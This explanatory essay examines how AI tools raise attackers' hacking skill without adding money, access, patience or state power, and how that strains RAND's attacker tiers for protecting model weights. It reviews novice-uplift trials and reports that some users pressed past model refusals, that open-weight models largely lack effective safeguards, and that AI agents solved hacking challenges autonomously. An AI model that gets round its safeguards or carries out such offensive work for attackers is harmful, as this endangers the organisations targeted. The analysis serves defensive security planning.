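# How AI assistance raises attackers' skill without raising their budget, access, patience or legal reach, and what that does to attacker tiers

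## How attackers are ranked when AI models are protected

Companies that develop advanced AI models plan their security against ranked classes of attacker, called attacker tiers. The lowest tier covers amateurs who work alone for a few days, and the highest covers the largest operations of the most capable states. A developer chooses the tier it wants to withstand and builds its defences to match. Using a single ranking assumes that technical skill, money, time, access and government powers rise together. AI tools that find software flaws and write attack code make that assumption less reliable, because they may increase an attacker's skill without increasing anything else. The size of this effect depends on how the tiers are defined and how developers use them.

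### Why anyone would steal a model's weights

The asset to protect is usually the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who copies the weights therefore avoids the expense of training. The thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. The developer can no longer monitor or restrict use of the copy, and cannot take it back. The report identifies at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the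 most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

Weights are also easier to guard than a model's other ingredients. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so copying them takes longer and is easier to notice.

### RAND's five tiers

Nevo and colleagues wanted to give developers and policymakers a common vocabulary for these threats. They interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and specialists in insider threats. In consultation with experts, they sorted hostile operations into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. The table defines each category.

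| Tier | People and expertise | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure already in place | Prior access to the target | State resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None | Not mentioned |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None | Not mentioned |
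| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; insiders have much less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million; insiders have much less | Major attack infrastructure | None for outside groups; significant for insiders | Not mentioned |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several fields, including hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | Not mentioned | Legal cover, interception of communications infrastructure, and more |
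| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in such fields, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | State-level access, developed over decades | As for OC4 |

The tiers classify operations, and one attacker can run operations in several tiers. When a skilled hacking group attacks many targets at random, that operation counts as OC1 or OC2. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. The titles in the first column are only illustrations, and where a title and a definition disagree, the definition applies.

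The definitions also work by comparison. An operation belongs to OC3 if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" ten experienced professionals with the stated time and money. Read strictly, an operation with fewer people qualifies if it can match those ten.

### Five attributes inside the tiers

The table's columns mix several kinds of advantage. Five of these kinds need separate names because AI may change one without changing the others.

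- Skill is the technical ability an operation can call on to find weaknesses, write tools and act inside a network, whether it comes from people or software. In RAND's definitions it takes the form of headcount and experience, from one person with limited expertise at OC1 to 1,000 specialists at OC5.
- Budget is the money an attacker can spend on one operation, as distinct from what that money buys. Every tier has a ceiling, from $1,000 to $1 billion.
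- Patience is the willingness and ability to keep working on one target for weeks, months or years. It corresponds to the time column, although RAND gives only a duration and leaves the attacker's motives out of the definitions.
- Prior access is a position, credential or physical presence that the attacker holds before the attack starts. Entry won by hacking does not count. OC1 and OC2 explicitly have none, and it first appears with the insiders in OC3.
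- Legal reach means powers that come from a state, such as compelling a company to cooperate, intercepting communications lawfully, or shielding operators from arrest. It enters at OC4, where the definition refers to legal cover and interception, and continues at OC5.

Skill, budget and patience increase at every tier, though at different rates. OC1 and OC2 both describe a single attacker, but OC2 has ten times the budget and weeks rather than days to work. Across the whole scale, headcount rises a thousandfold and budget a millionfold. Prior access and legal reach don't rise gradually. An attacker either has staff access or doesn't, and attackers in the lower tiers have no state power at all.

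Infrastructure does not fit neatly under any of the five. It consists of servers, tools and footholds that an attacker built up before the operation began, so it is neither the budget for this operation nor access to this target. For example, a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. For a state that already keeps a stock of such flaws and reuses them, as Nevo and colleagues point out, one more attack costs far less. Two operations with the same budget can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on what the attackers had already bought or built.

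### One scale for all of it

In their RAND report, Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access and infrastructure, but reduce these factors to "a single scale". The tier definitions also include time and state resources, which are missing from that list. Each tier includes, by definition, the capacities of all the tiers below it.

An attacker can be described by five values, one for each attribute. If the tiers are cumulative, a higher tier must be at least as high as a lower one on all five values, so any two tiers can be compared. Real attackers may not be so easy to rank. A lone hacker prepared to spend two years on one company has more patience but less money than a rich criminal group that moves on after a week. Neither ranks above the other until someone decides how much patience is worth in dollars. A single scale avoids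 that decision by leaving out such mixed cases.

The cumulative rule also fills gaps in the definitions. The OC4 definition does not mention prior access to the target, but OC3 includes insiders, so an OC4 operation must also count as having an insider's access. This is a reasonable assumption about an intelligence service, which can recruit or place people, but a strange one about someone who reached OC4 on technical ability alone.

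The simplification was accepted because AI developers were already publishing policies that matched stronger models to stricter safeguards, and graded safeguards require graded threats. Nevo and colleagues describe the tiers as thresholds along a continuum and ask readers to choose the one that "best fits" an operation, then adapt it where the fit is poor. As long as skill came only from people, who have to be found, paid and organised, there was also some reason to expect the columns to move together.

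### From a tier to a set of safeguards

To turn the ranking into protection, Nevo and colleagues first listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. The other five cover attacks specific to AI systems, unusual routes into data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. A vector qualified if the team found evidence that it had been used successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The length of the list matters because a single open vector is usually enough to compromise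 an organisation.

The experts then helped estimate how feasible each vector is for each tier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance of success, from up to 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5. The scores are rounded summaries of opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. Nevo and colleagues revised the estimates over several rounds and in workshops, and threw out claims that recorded attacks contradicted.

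What the percentages measure is fairly specific:

- The score concerns one operation from the tier against one arbitrary target, and it reflects the member of the tier most capable of that particular attack.
- The target is an average technology company with only widely available security. Where a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, the target has that defence.
- Success means real progress towards the weights. The attack may be one link in a longer chain, but a foothold on a device with no useful permissions does not count.
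- Three things must hold at once. The weakness exists in the target, the attacker is able to exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and the risk.

The last condition can be written as p = P(weakness present, attacker able, attacker willing), where p is the chance that the score represents. A tier may score low on a vector because its members lack the ability, or because the attempt would cost too much or send them to prison, and any of these reasons can produce the same score. More skill improves the attacker's ability but may have little effect on willingness or on whether the weakness is present.

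Because p is the chance that a single operation succeeds, the chance that any operation succeeds also depends on the number of attempts. If n operations each succeed independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.2, the upper edge of a score of 1, this is about 67 percent for five attempts and about 89 percent for ten. Assuming independence probably overstates these chances, since attackers facing the same target will often fail for the same reason. But Nevo and colleagues also note that many attempts from a tier raise the odds that one gets through.

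The final step assigns safeguards to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the security a system needs against the attacker tier of the same number. A safeguard against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose matching tier scores above 1 on that vector. For example, OC1 scores 1 and OC2 scores 2 on finding and exploiting a zero-day (a software flaw that its vendor does not yet know about or has not yet fixed), so safeguards against this vector start at SL2. The right-hand column below applies the rule to all 38 vectors, using a count from RAND's score table.

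| Security level | What the system should stop | Vectors that first need a safeguard at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | 10 |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | 5 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | 14 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 8 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1 |

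A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart its attackers, while the SL5 standard is more cautious and requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system does. The vector counts don't measure difficulty, because SL5 adds only one new vector, a military takeover, even though a top-priority state operation is better at nearly everything.

Nevo and colleagues started from this rule, then adjusted the levels for interactions between safeguards and for the need for several layers in case one fails. SL1 consists largely of what comes with modern commercial products, such as multifactor authentication and access logs. SL2 adds the industry's best practices, applied everywhere without blind spots, and keeps the weights on servers and off employees' own machines, but its threat model still excludes insiders. At SL3 the defender has to assume that an attacker may have unexpected access, so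 the organisation cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through narrow software interfaces, and runs a programme against insider threats. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that the missing measures might take around five years to develop and deploy.

A developer that places its likely attackers a tier too low leaves vectors they can use without safeguards. If it places them too high, it pays for isolation and staff controls that slow down its own research.

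### Who plans by tiers now

Developers use such classes of attacker in their current safety policies, although they do not all keep RAND's labels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) links them to what a model can do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the concern is individuals and relatively small teams, along with opportunistic theft of weights. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons of these types, the concern extends to well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. For models that could automate AI research, it extends to users backed by "top-tier states" and, separately, to malicious insiders with the fullest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic expects both of the higher thresholds to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". That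 is a slightly odd match for top-tier states, since RAND designed SL4 against their standard operations and reserved SL5 for the operations they care about most.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. For the first threshold, it plans to maintain or improve its own set of protections, called ASL-3. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 with its model Claude Opus 4, it described the security half as protecting weights against "non-state threat actors". In May 2025 it narrowed that half further by excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. For future models, Anthropic has dropped fixed lists of controls as too rigid. It prefers to specify what argument a developer should make and which actors the argument should address, so the choice of attackers now matters more.

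Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on April 17, 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insider threats and well-resourced non-state actors to RAND's SL2. RAND places both kinds of attacker in OC3, so the new level falls between RAND's SL2 and SL3.

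*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The first commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is that signatories adopt "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", as quoted by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

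## What it means to say that AI raises skill alone

Years before RAND sorted attackers into tiers, Brundage, Avin and colleagues predicted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI would increase the number of actors able to carry out a given attack, the rate at which they could do it, and the range of targets worth attacking. They reasoned mostly from cost. If software does a task more cheaply than a person, more people can afford the attack, and if copies of the software can work in parallel, those who could already afford it can attack more often. They did not separate skill from money, and they also allowed for a change in motive, since people may be more willing to attack when they are harder to trace and further removed from their victims.

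Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a more detailed forecast in January 2024. A table in its *Impact of AI on cyber threat* divides attackers into three classes, from highly capable states down to novices, and gives a separate forecast for each class and type of task. It lists skill and resources together under the heading of capability. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) was stating that AI had already "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals, and that sophistication no longer reliably showed who was behind an attack. The report draws on selected case studies, so it is better evidence that such attackers exist than of how common they are.

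### The argument and what would refute it

The claim that AI raises skill alone is narrower than any of these. It belongs to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI raises the skill of attackers with few resources.
2. It leaves their budget, prior access, patience and legal reach roughly unchanged.
3. Attacker tiers rely on all of these attributes rising together.
4. So the tiers now misdescribe some attackers.

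The claim that AI raises attackers' skill would be wrong if novices with current AI tools did no better in well-run trials than novices without them, and if untrained people who used AI in real attacks achieved nothing that untrained people had not achieved before. A trial that finds no effect is evidence only against the tools it tested, which may be a year out of date by the time the results appear.

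The premise that AI leaves budget, access, patience and legal reach unchanged would be wrong if AI directly supplied any of them. It could supply access by getting an impostor hired at the target, or patience by keeping an operation going for months after its owner would have lost interest. There are hints of both. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean IT workers who used AI to scale up fraudulent employment. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to prepare for attackers whom AI makes more persistent.

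This premise is compatible with cheaper attacks, because they leave the attacker with the same amount to spend. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main risk from AI in hacking is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to confine complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Such a collapse would not change an attacker's budget, but it would make a small budget less of a restraint.

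Whether the tiers rely on attackers' attributes rising together depends on how documents define the tiers and how people use them. RAND's tiers are cumulative by definition, which supports the premise that they do. The premise would fail if developers treated the tiers as loose labels and assessed money, access and skill separately for each threat. A defender of the tiers could also argue that AI may call only for new feasibility scores rather than new tiers, since RAND presents its scores as estimates of the present that could change substantially.

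The conclusion also rests on an assumption missing from the premises, that the attributes an attacker still lacks affect what the attacker can do. If lone attackers with AI succeeded and failed at exactly the same attack vectors as a crime syndicate, they would belong in OC3 and the scale would be fine. The tiers misdescribe them only if they match the syndicate on some vectors, such as finding software flaws, and remain amateurs on others, such as bribing employees.

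### Two measures of uplift

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than without it. Nobody can observe the same person in both conditions at once, so experimenters usually compare groups. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a human uplift study as one that measures how access to an AI system affects human performance on a task, relative to a control group. They call the term a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

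Uplift can mean the difference between the success rate with AI (p₁) and the rate without it (p₀), or the ratio p₁ / p₀, and which group gained more can depend on the measure. In an invented example, novices go from 2 percent to 10 percent and professionals from 40 percent to 60 percent. The professionals gained more by difference (20 percentage points against 8), while the novices gained more by ratio (5 against 1.5).

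The difference is the number of extra successes per hundred attempts, so it is closer to the harm that defenders suffer, but it still has to be multiplied by the number of attempts. If 1,000 novices and 50 professionals each try once, AI adds 80 successful attacks by novices and only 10 by professionals, even though each professional gained more. The ratio is useful for judging how outdated an old estimate for one group is. The NCSC forecast "significant uplift (from low base)" for novices in phishing and similar tasks, and the low base matters because a large ratio may then be a small difference.

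Both measures have problems at the extremes. The ratio is undefined if nobody succeeds without AI, and it is fragile if hardly anyone does. If one person in 50 succeeds without AI and three in 50 succeed with it, the ratio of 3 depends on just two additional successes. The difference is capped when the baseline is high, since a group that already succeeds 90 percent of the time can gain at most ten percentage points. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) skip the uplift estimate in their cyber models for any step with a baseline above 85 percent.

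Success rates per attempt also don't measure how many attempts an attacker makes. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. An attacker who makes many more attempts at the same success rate is more dangerous without being more skilled.

The answer also depends on the date it applies to. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate how well users do with AI now with how well they would do after a few years of practice. A trial measures current performance, but a developer deciding whether to release a model often wants to know how well users would do after those years of practice.

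### Advice, code and execution

How much skill an attacker gains depends on what the AI does. If a chatbot only gives advice, the attacker's own ability limits the benefit, because they still have to understand the answer, notice when it is wrong and carry it out. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions of a hacking challenge. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their execution throughout.

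Written code removes more of the work, although someone still has to run it and fix it when it breaks. Attackers have long borrowed skill in this form. So-called script kiddies run malicious programs that better programmers wrote, so they depend on a suitable program already existing. According to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent can now write and run such programs on demand.

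An agent also carries out the steps itself. In tests by Sperisen and colleagues, an agent solved hacking challenges from prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human did little except deal with hung processes. The operation can therefore become more skilled without the person doing so. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reported that attackers were already using models to perform attacks as well as to advise on them. A year later, Anthropic attributed most of the operations in its new report to AI's "direct execution or orchestration", in a passage quoted by the news site CyberScoop.

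Some evidence from education suggests that people's output can exceed their understanding even without agents. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) compares students who returned to its security competitions before and after AI tools became widely available. The later group improved at nearly half the rate of the earlier one, after controlling for time on the platform. The study covers students rather than criminals, and the organisation has a teaching product to promote. New entrants also arrived better prepared than any cohort in six years, so the results don't show only decline.

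RAND's tiers classify operations, so it doesn't matter to them whether the skill comes from the person or the software. But an operator can lose access to skill that comes from software. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, all of which it banned. An operator who relied on one of those accounts lost the skill it provided, at least until they opened another or moved to a model they could run themselves.

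### Why more skill may not mean more success

An attack usually needs several things at once, so its chance of success is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each need. Suppose an attack needs only skill and access. The numbers below are invented.

| Chance that skill is sufficient | Chance that access is sufficient | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
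| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

An attacker with poor access whose skill rises from 0.1 to 0.9 still fails more than nine times in ten, because poor access limits the chance of success to 0.1 even with perfect skill. For an attacker with good access, the same improvement in skill raises the chance of success from 0.09 to 0.81.

Multiplying the two chances assumes that they are independent, meaning that attackers with access are no more or less likely to have enough skill. This is often false. For example, an employee with access to a system tends to know how it works. If skill and access always came together, the chance in the top row would be 0.1 instead of 0.01. The ceiling holds whatever the correlation, because an attack that needs access cannot succeed more often than access is available.

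Murray and colleagues apply the same multiplication to longer chains, estimating the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. They also note that an attacker's skill may affect many steps at once, which makes it more valuable than the two-factor example suggests. If three otherwise independent steps each depend on skill alone, and greater skill raises the chance of completing each one from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance of completing all three rises from 0.001 to about 0.73.

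In the table, the rise in skill multiplies success by nine at every level of access, but it adds 8 percentage points when access is poor and 72 when access is good. A hacking challenge typically gives every participant a connection to a vulnerable machine, which in effect sets access close to 1. The percentage-point gain measured in such a challenge will therefore overstate what the same people would gain against a target they struggle to reach, even if the ratio stays the same.

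A stage can also be a bottleneck because it takes a lot of resources. Rodriguez and colleagues look for stages that present significant hurdles to the attacker, which according to Murray and colleagues means any step that takes at least 10 percent of the attack's estimated resources. The resources needed for each stage add up, but the chances of success multiply, so eliminating one stage's resource needs saves only those resources and doesn't help if another stage is impossible. A cheap tool doesn't always make an attack easy either. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device, which an amateur could afford, but someone still has to connect it to the right machine.

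For the same reason, researchers worry about skill more in some fields than in others. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, where controls on fissile material hold back would-be builders, with biological weapons, where the skill to carry out complex laboratory procedures is one of the main barriers. Better advice does little for a would-be nuclear builder because it doesn't supply the fissile material.

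### When one attribute can replace another

The main difficulty with the argument is that attackers can often make up for a lack of one attribute with another. A skilled attacker can break into a network without prior access. An attacker with money can buy a finished exploit, hire someone with the skill, or bribe someone for access. In these cases, simply multiplying the attributes gives the wrong answer.

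Murray and colleagues model alternative routes with an OR gate, meaning that any one route is enough. If a is the chance that the attacker already has the necessary access, h is the chance of hacking in, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − h). If a stays at 0.1 and AI raises h from 0.05 to 0.6 (invented numbers again), the chance of getting in rises from about 0.15 to 0.64. If the chance of having the skill needed for the rest of the attack also rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance of overall success rises from about 0.01 to about 0.58. It is no longer capped at 0.1, even though the attacker's prior access hasn't changed.

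The claim that AI raises skill independently of the other attributes is ambiguous. It can mean that AI directly changes skill but does not itself give the attacker money, a staff badge or a government's protection, which is defensible and can be tested with evidence. It can also mean that the other attributes no longer matter once skill has risen, which is wrong. In the table, the same gain in skill was worth nine times as many percentage points to the attacker with good access. Budget also matters because it affects how much skill AI can provide. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports the NCSC's view that only highly capable states will have the resources to build their own offensive models by 2027, while everyone else uses off-the-shelf ones.

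Testing whether AI raises skill alone requires looking at what attackers had before the attack began. If someone with no credentials uses AI-written code to steal a password, the theft is evidence of higher skill but not of prior access. Skill is harder to separate from budget over a series of attacks, because the ransom from one can fund the next. The premise that AI leaves attackers' other attributes roughly unchanged is therefore safer for a single operation than for an attacker's whole career.

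Skill can also replace some of the other attributes better than others. It can often make up for a missing password on an internet-connected system. It is a much poorer substitute for legal reach, because a skilled attacker may be able to hide from the police but cannot make a government refuse to extradite him.

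## Experiments on whether AI makes novices capable attackers

The premise that AI raises the skill of attackers with few resources is the easiest part of the argument to test by experiment. Several teams have tried since 2024, and their results differ widely, partly because they measured different things and partly because the models improved quickly between studies.

Most of the studies use capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants attack a deliberately vulnerable system or program and retrieve hidden text to prove they succeeded.

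### Meta's study of a 2024 chatbot

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 62 volunteers from Meta's staff attempted hacking challenges with and without the company's model Llama 3 405B. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on one challenge with a search engine but no AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 as a chatbot. The challenges ran on Hack The Box, a commercial site for practising hacking. The researchers counted how many phases of an attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges on the machine.

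With the chatbot, the non-experts completed 22 percent more phases and the experts completed 6 percent fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The non-experts also spent about nine minutes less on each phase. One expert described the AI as being "as bad as I am" at this kind of problem. No non-expert finished all the phases of either challenge.

Even the 22 percent is hard to interpret. Everyone used the chatbot second, after an hour's practice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Wan and colleagues also list effects that could have hidden a benefit. Some sessions overran into people's meetings, and some participants let the model finish long answers so the observers would have the complete output. Success rates varied so much between people that the study could only have detected a large effect.

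The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the model could barely hack. Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 attack a Windows machine on its own in 85 runs. It found open ports and sometimes identified weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit one failed. A chatbot like that could explain things to a novice but could add little hacking skill of its own.

### RAND's randomised trial

RAND ran a larger trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers randomly gave half of the participants access to AI, so practice could not favour one group as it did at Meta. The models, which participants used as chatbots, included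 OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish. AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. AI access raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technically experienced participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

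A gain that is not statistically significant can still be large. Suppose novices made up half of the sample, so about 39 had AI and 39 did not. If completion rates were near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 22 points. A measured gain of 18 points would then be compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 40. The 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain, with a margin of about 31 points. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

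On the harder chains, a novice who gets halfway with AI's help counts as a failure, just like one who never got started, so completion rates can be near zero in both groups even when AI helped a lot along the way. Results for single questions are more informative here, and the early "onboarding" gains appeared in those results.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these speedups were not statistically significant either. They also exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, the AI group would include more slow finishers, and the average would understate how much AI sped up each person.

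Safeguards also got in the way. Half of the participants with AI (about 39 people) had the model refuse to answer at least once, and 40 percent of those (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards on. That is the right measure for an attacker who uses ordinary commercial accounts, but it may be too low for one who uses a model without safeguards.

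The two studies also used different kinds of beginner. Meta's non-experts already had technical backgrounds, so they probably resemble RAND's technical participants more than its novices. If so, the small gain for RAND's technical participants in 2025 is the better comparison with Meta's result, and the help chatbots gave such people had not grown much in the year between the studies.

### The same challenges with an agent

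The models tested in RAND's trial were old by the time RAND published it in May 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures length by the time a human expert would need, and requires the model to succeed 80 percent of the time. At that rate, models from August 2025 were nearly two doublings behind the leading models by May 2026.

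Sperisen and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the trial, therefore retried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour from prompts that showed no expertise, and the whole set cost less than $20 in usage fees. Some of these were challenges that almost none of the trial's participants had solved in eight hours with a chatbot.

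Sperisen and colleagues measured what the agent could do when researchers typed simple prompts, and inferred from this what a novice could do with it. They recruited no novices and ran no control group, so this was not a second trial. The inference is plausible, but it assumes that a novice can install the agent, ask for roughly the right thing, and notice when a process has hung. The researchers also knew that every challenge had a solution, so they had no reason to give up when the agent seemed to be making no progress.

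The trial's control group still allows a rough comparison. Hardly anyone without AI succeeded on the harder chains, so the baseline rate p₀ is close to zero. If a novice with the agent succeeded only half as often as the agent did when the researchers ran it, p₁ would be about 50 percent, and the uplift would be about 50 percentage points on chains where chatbots had added almost nothing. The one-half ratio is an assumption that nobody measured, but the true ratio would have to be very small for the uplift to disappear.

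The models were newer and also ran as an agent instead of a chatbot, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. A novice using the 2026 models in a chat window might have done much worse than the agent, because the novice would have had to carry out the steps.

The measurements of time and cost also have a small flaw, because at least one attack didn't start from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same system. They treat this as a finding too, since a real company that has only partly cleaned up after a break-in may leave the next agent a similar head start.

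No experiment has yet given a current agent to a group of real novices and compared them with a group who don't have it. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, tried something like this with a single student, who had about six years' experience of running computer systems but none of hacking. She used an open-source agent framework on challenges from an Austrian competition, and the paper compares her performance with survey answers from 29 people who had attempted the same competition. The agent mainly gave her an overview of the problem and a structure to work from, which fits the onboarding effect in RAND's trial. The study is weak evidence about novices in general, because its only participant was motivated and was one of the paper's two authors.

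Refusals and account bans may not protect against this kind of help for long, because anyone can download and run open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that one of these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's retest. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, only four months after Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. Safeguards hardly impeded AISI's tests of the open models.

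### Whether novices or experts gain more

AI assistance narrows the gap between the lowest attacker tiers and those above them if novices gain more from it than experts do. If experts gain more, everyone may become more dangerous while the order of the tiers stays the same.

The best evidence that AI closes the gap between novices and experts comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code and is one way people find software flaws. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues asked 24 novices and 24 experts to analyse two programs each, with AI features for only one of them, chosen at random. The researchers graded participants' understanding from their written explanations of how each program worked. AI raised the novices' comprehension rate by about 98 percent, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and the model's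 false claims about vulnerabilities sometimes made them do worse.

This is a large effect on a narrow skill. Participants only had to understand the code, which they could read but not run. The novices were hardly beginners, because the researchers looked for people who had already used AI for reverse engineering, including students with relevant experience. The study also used only two programs, a small sample of the software an attacker might meet.

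In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested something closer to an attack. They built a benchmark of eight offensive tasks that a low-skilled opportunist might realistically try, and divided each into steps. In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, using either code written by mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks.

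A second analysis, which pooled the effects from the eight tasks, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59 percent chance (interval 46 to 72 percent) that a random participant with AI code would outperform a random participant without it, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Che and colleagues acknowledge that eight tasks are too few to settle the question.

They also report that weaker performers benefited most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since people chosen for low scores on one task would probably do better on the next, whatever tools they had. The ten models in the benchmark rarely refused requests made one step at a time, whereas half of the AI users in RAND's trial met refusals.

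A much larger comparison had more mixed results. In 2025 Hack The Box ran a three-day competition with 36 challenges and compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 percent. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

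The top AI-assisted teams completed challenges three to four times faster than human-only teams, while lower-ranked AI-assisted teams were 12.5 percent slower than comparable teams without AI, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Weaker teams often let the agent run in unproductive loops, which Hack The Box attributed to poor supervision and unfamiliarity with the tools. Mid-ranked teams did best on challenges of medium difficulty, where the AI advantage reached 3.89 times.

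The ratios also don't show how many extra challenges each group solved. Among the top teams, the solve rate was 27 percent with AI and 16 percent without it, a difference of 11 points. The overall ratio of 3.2 would represent a bigger difference only if the human-only teams as a whole had a solve rate above 5 percent.

There are several reasons not to lean heavily on these figures:

- Teams decided for themselves whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill, effort or available time before the event began.
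- The rankings come from the competition itself. A weak team that AI lifted into the middle of the table would count as a mid-level team, which makes the gain at the bottom look smaller than it was.
- If the top 5 percent was taken separately within each group, it contained only six AI-assisted teams.
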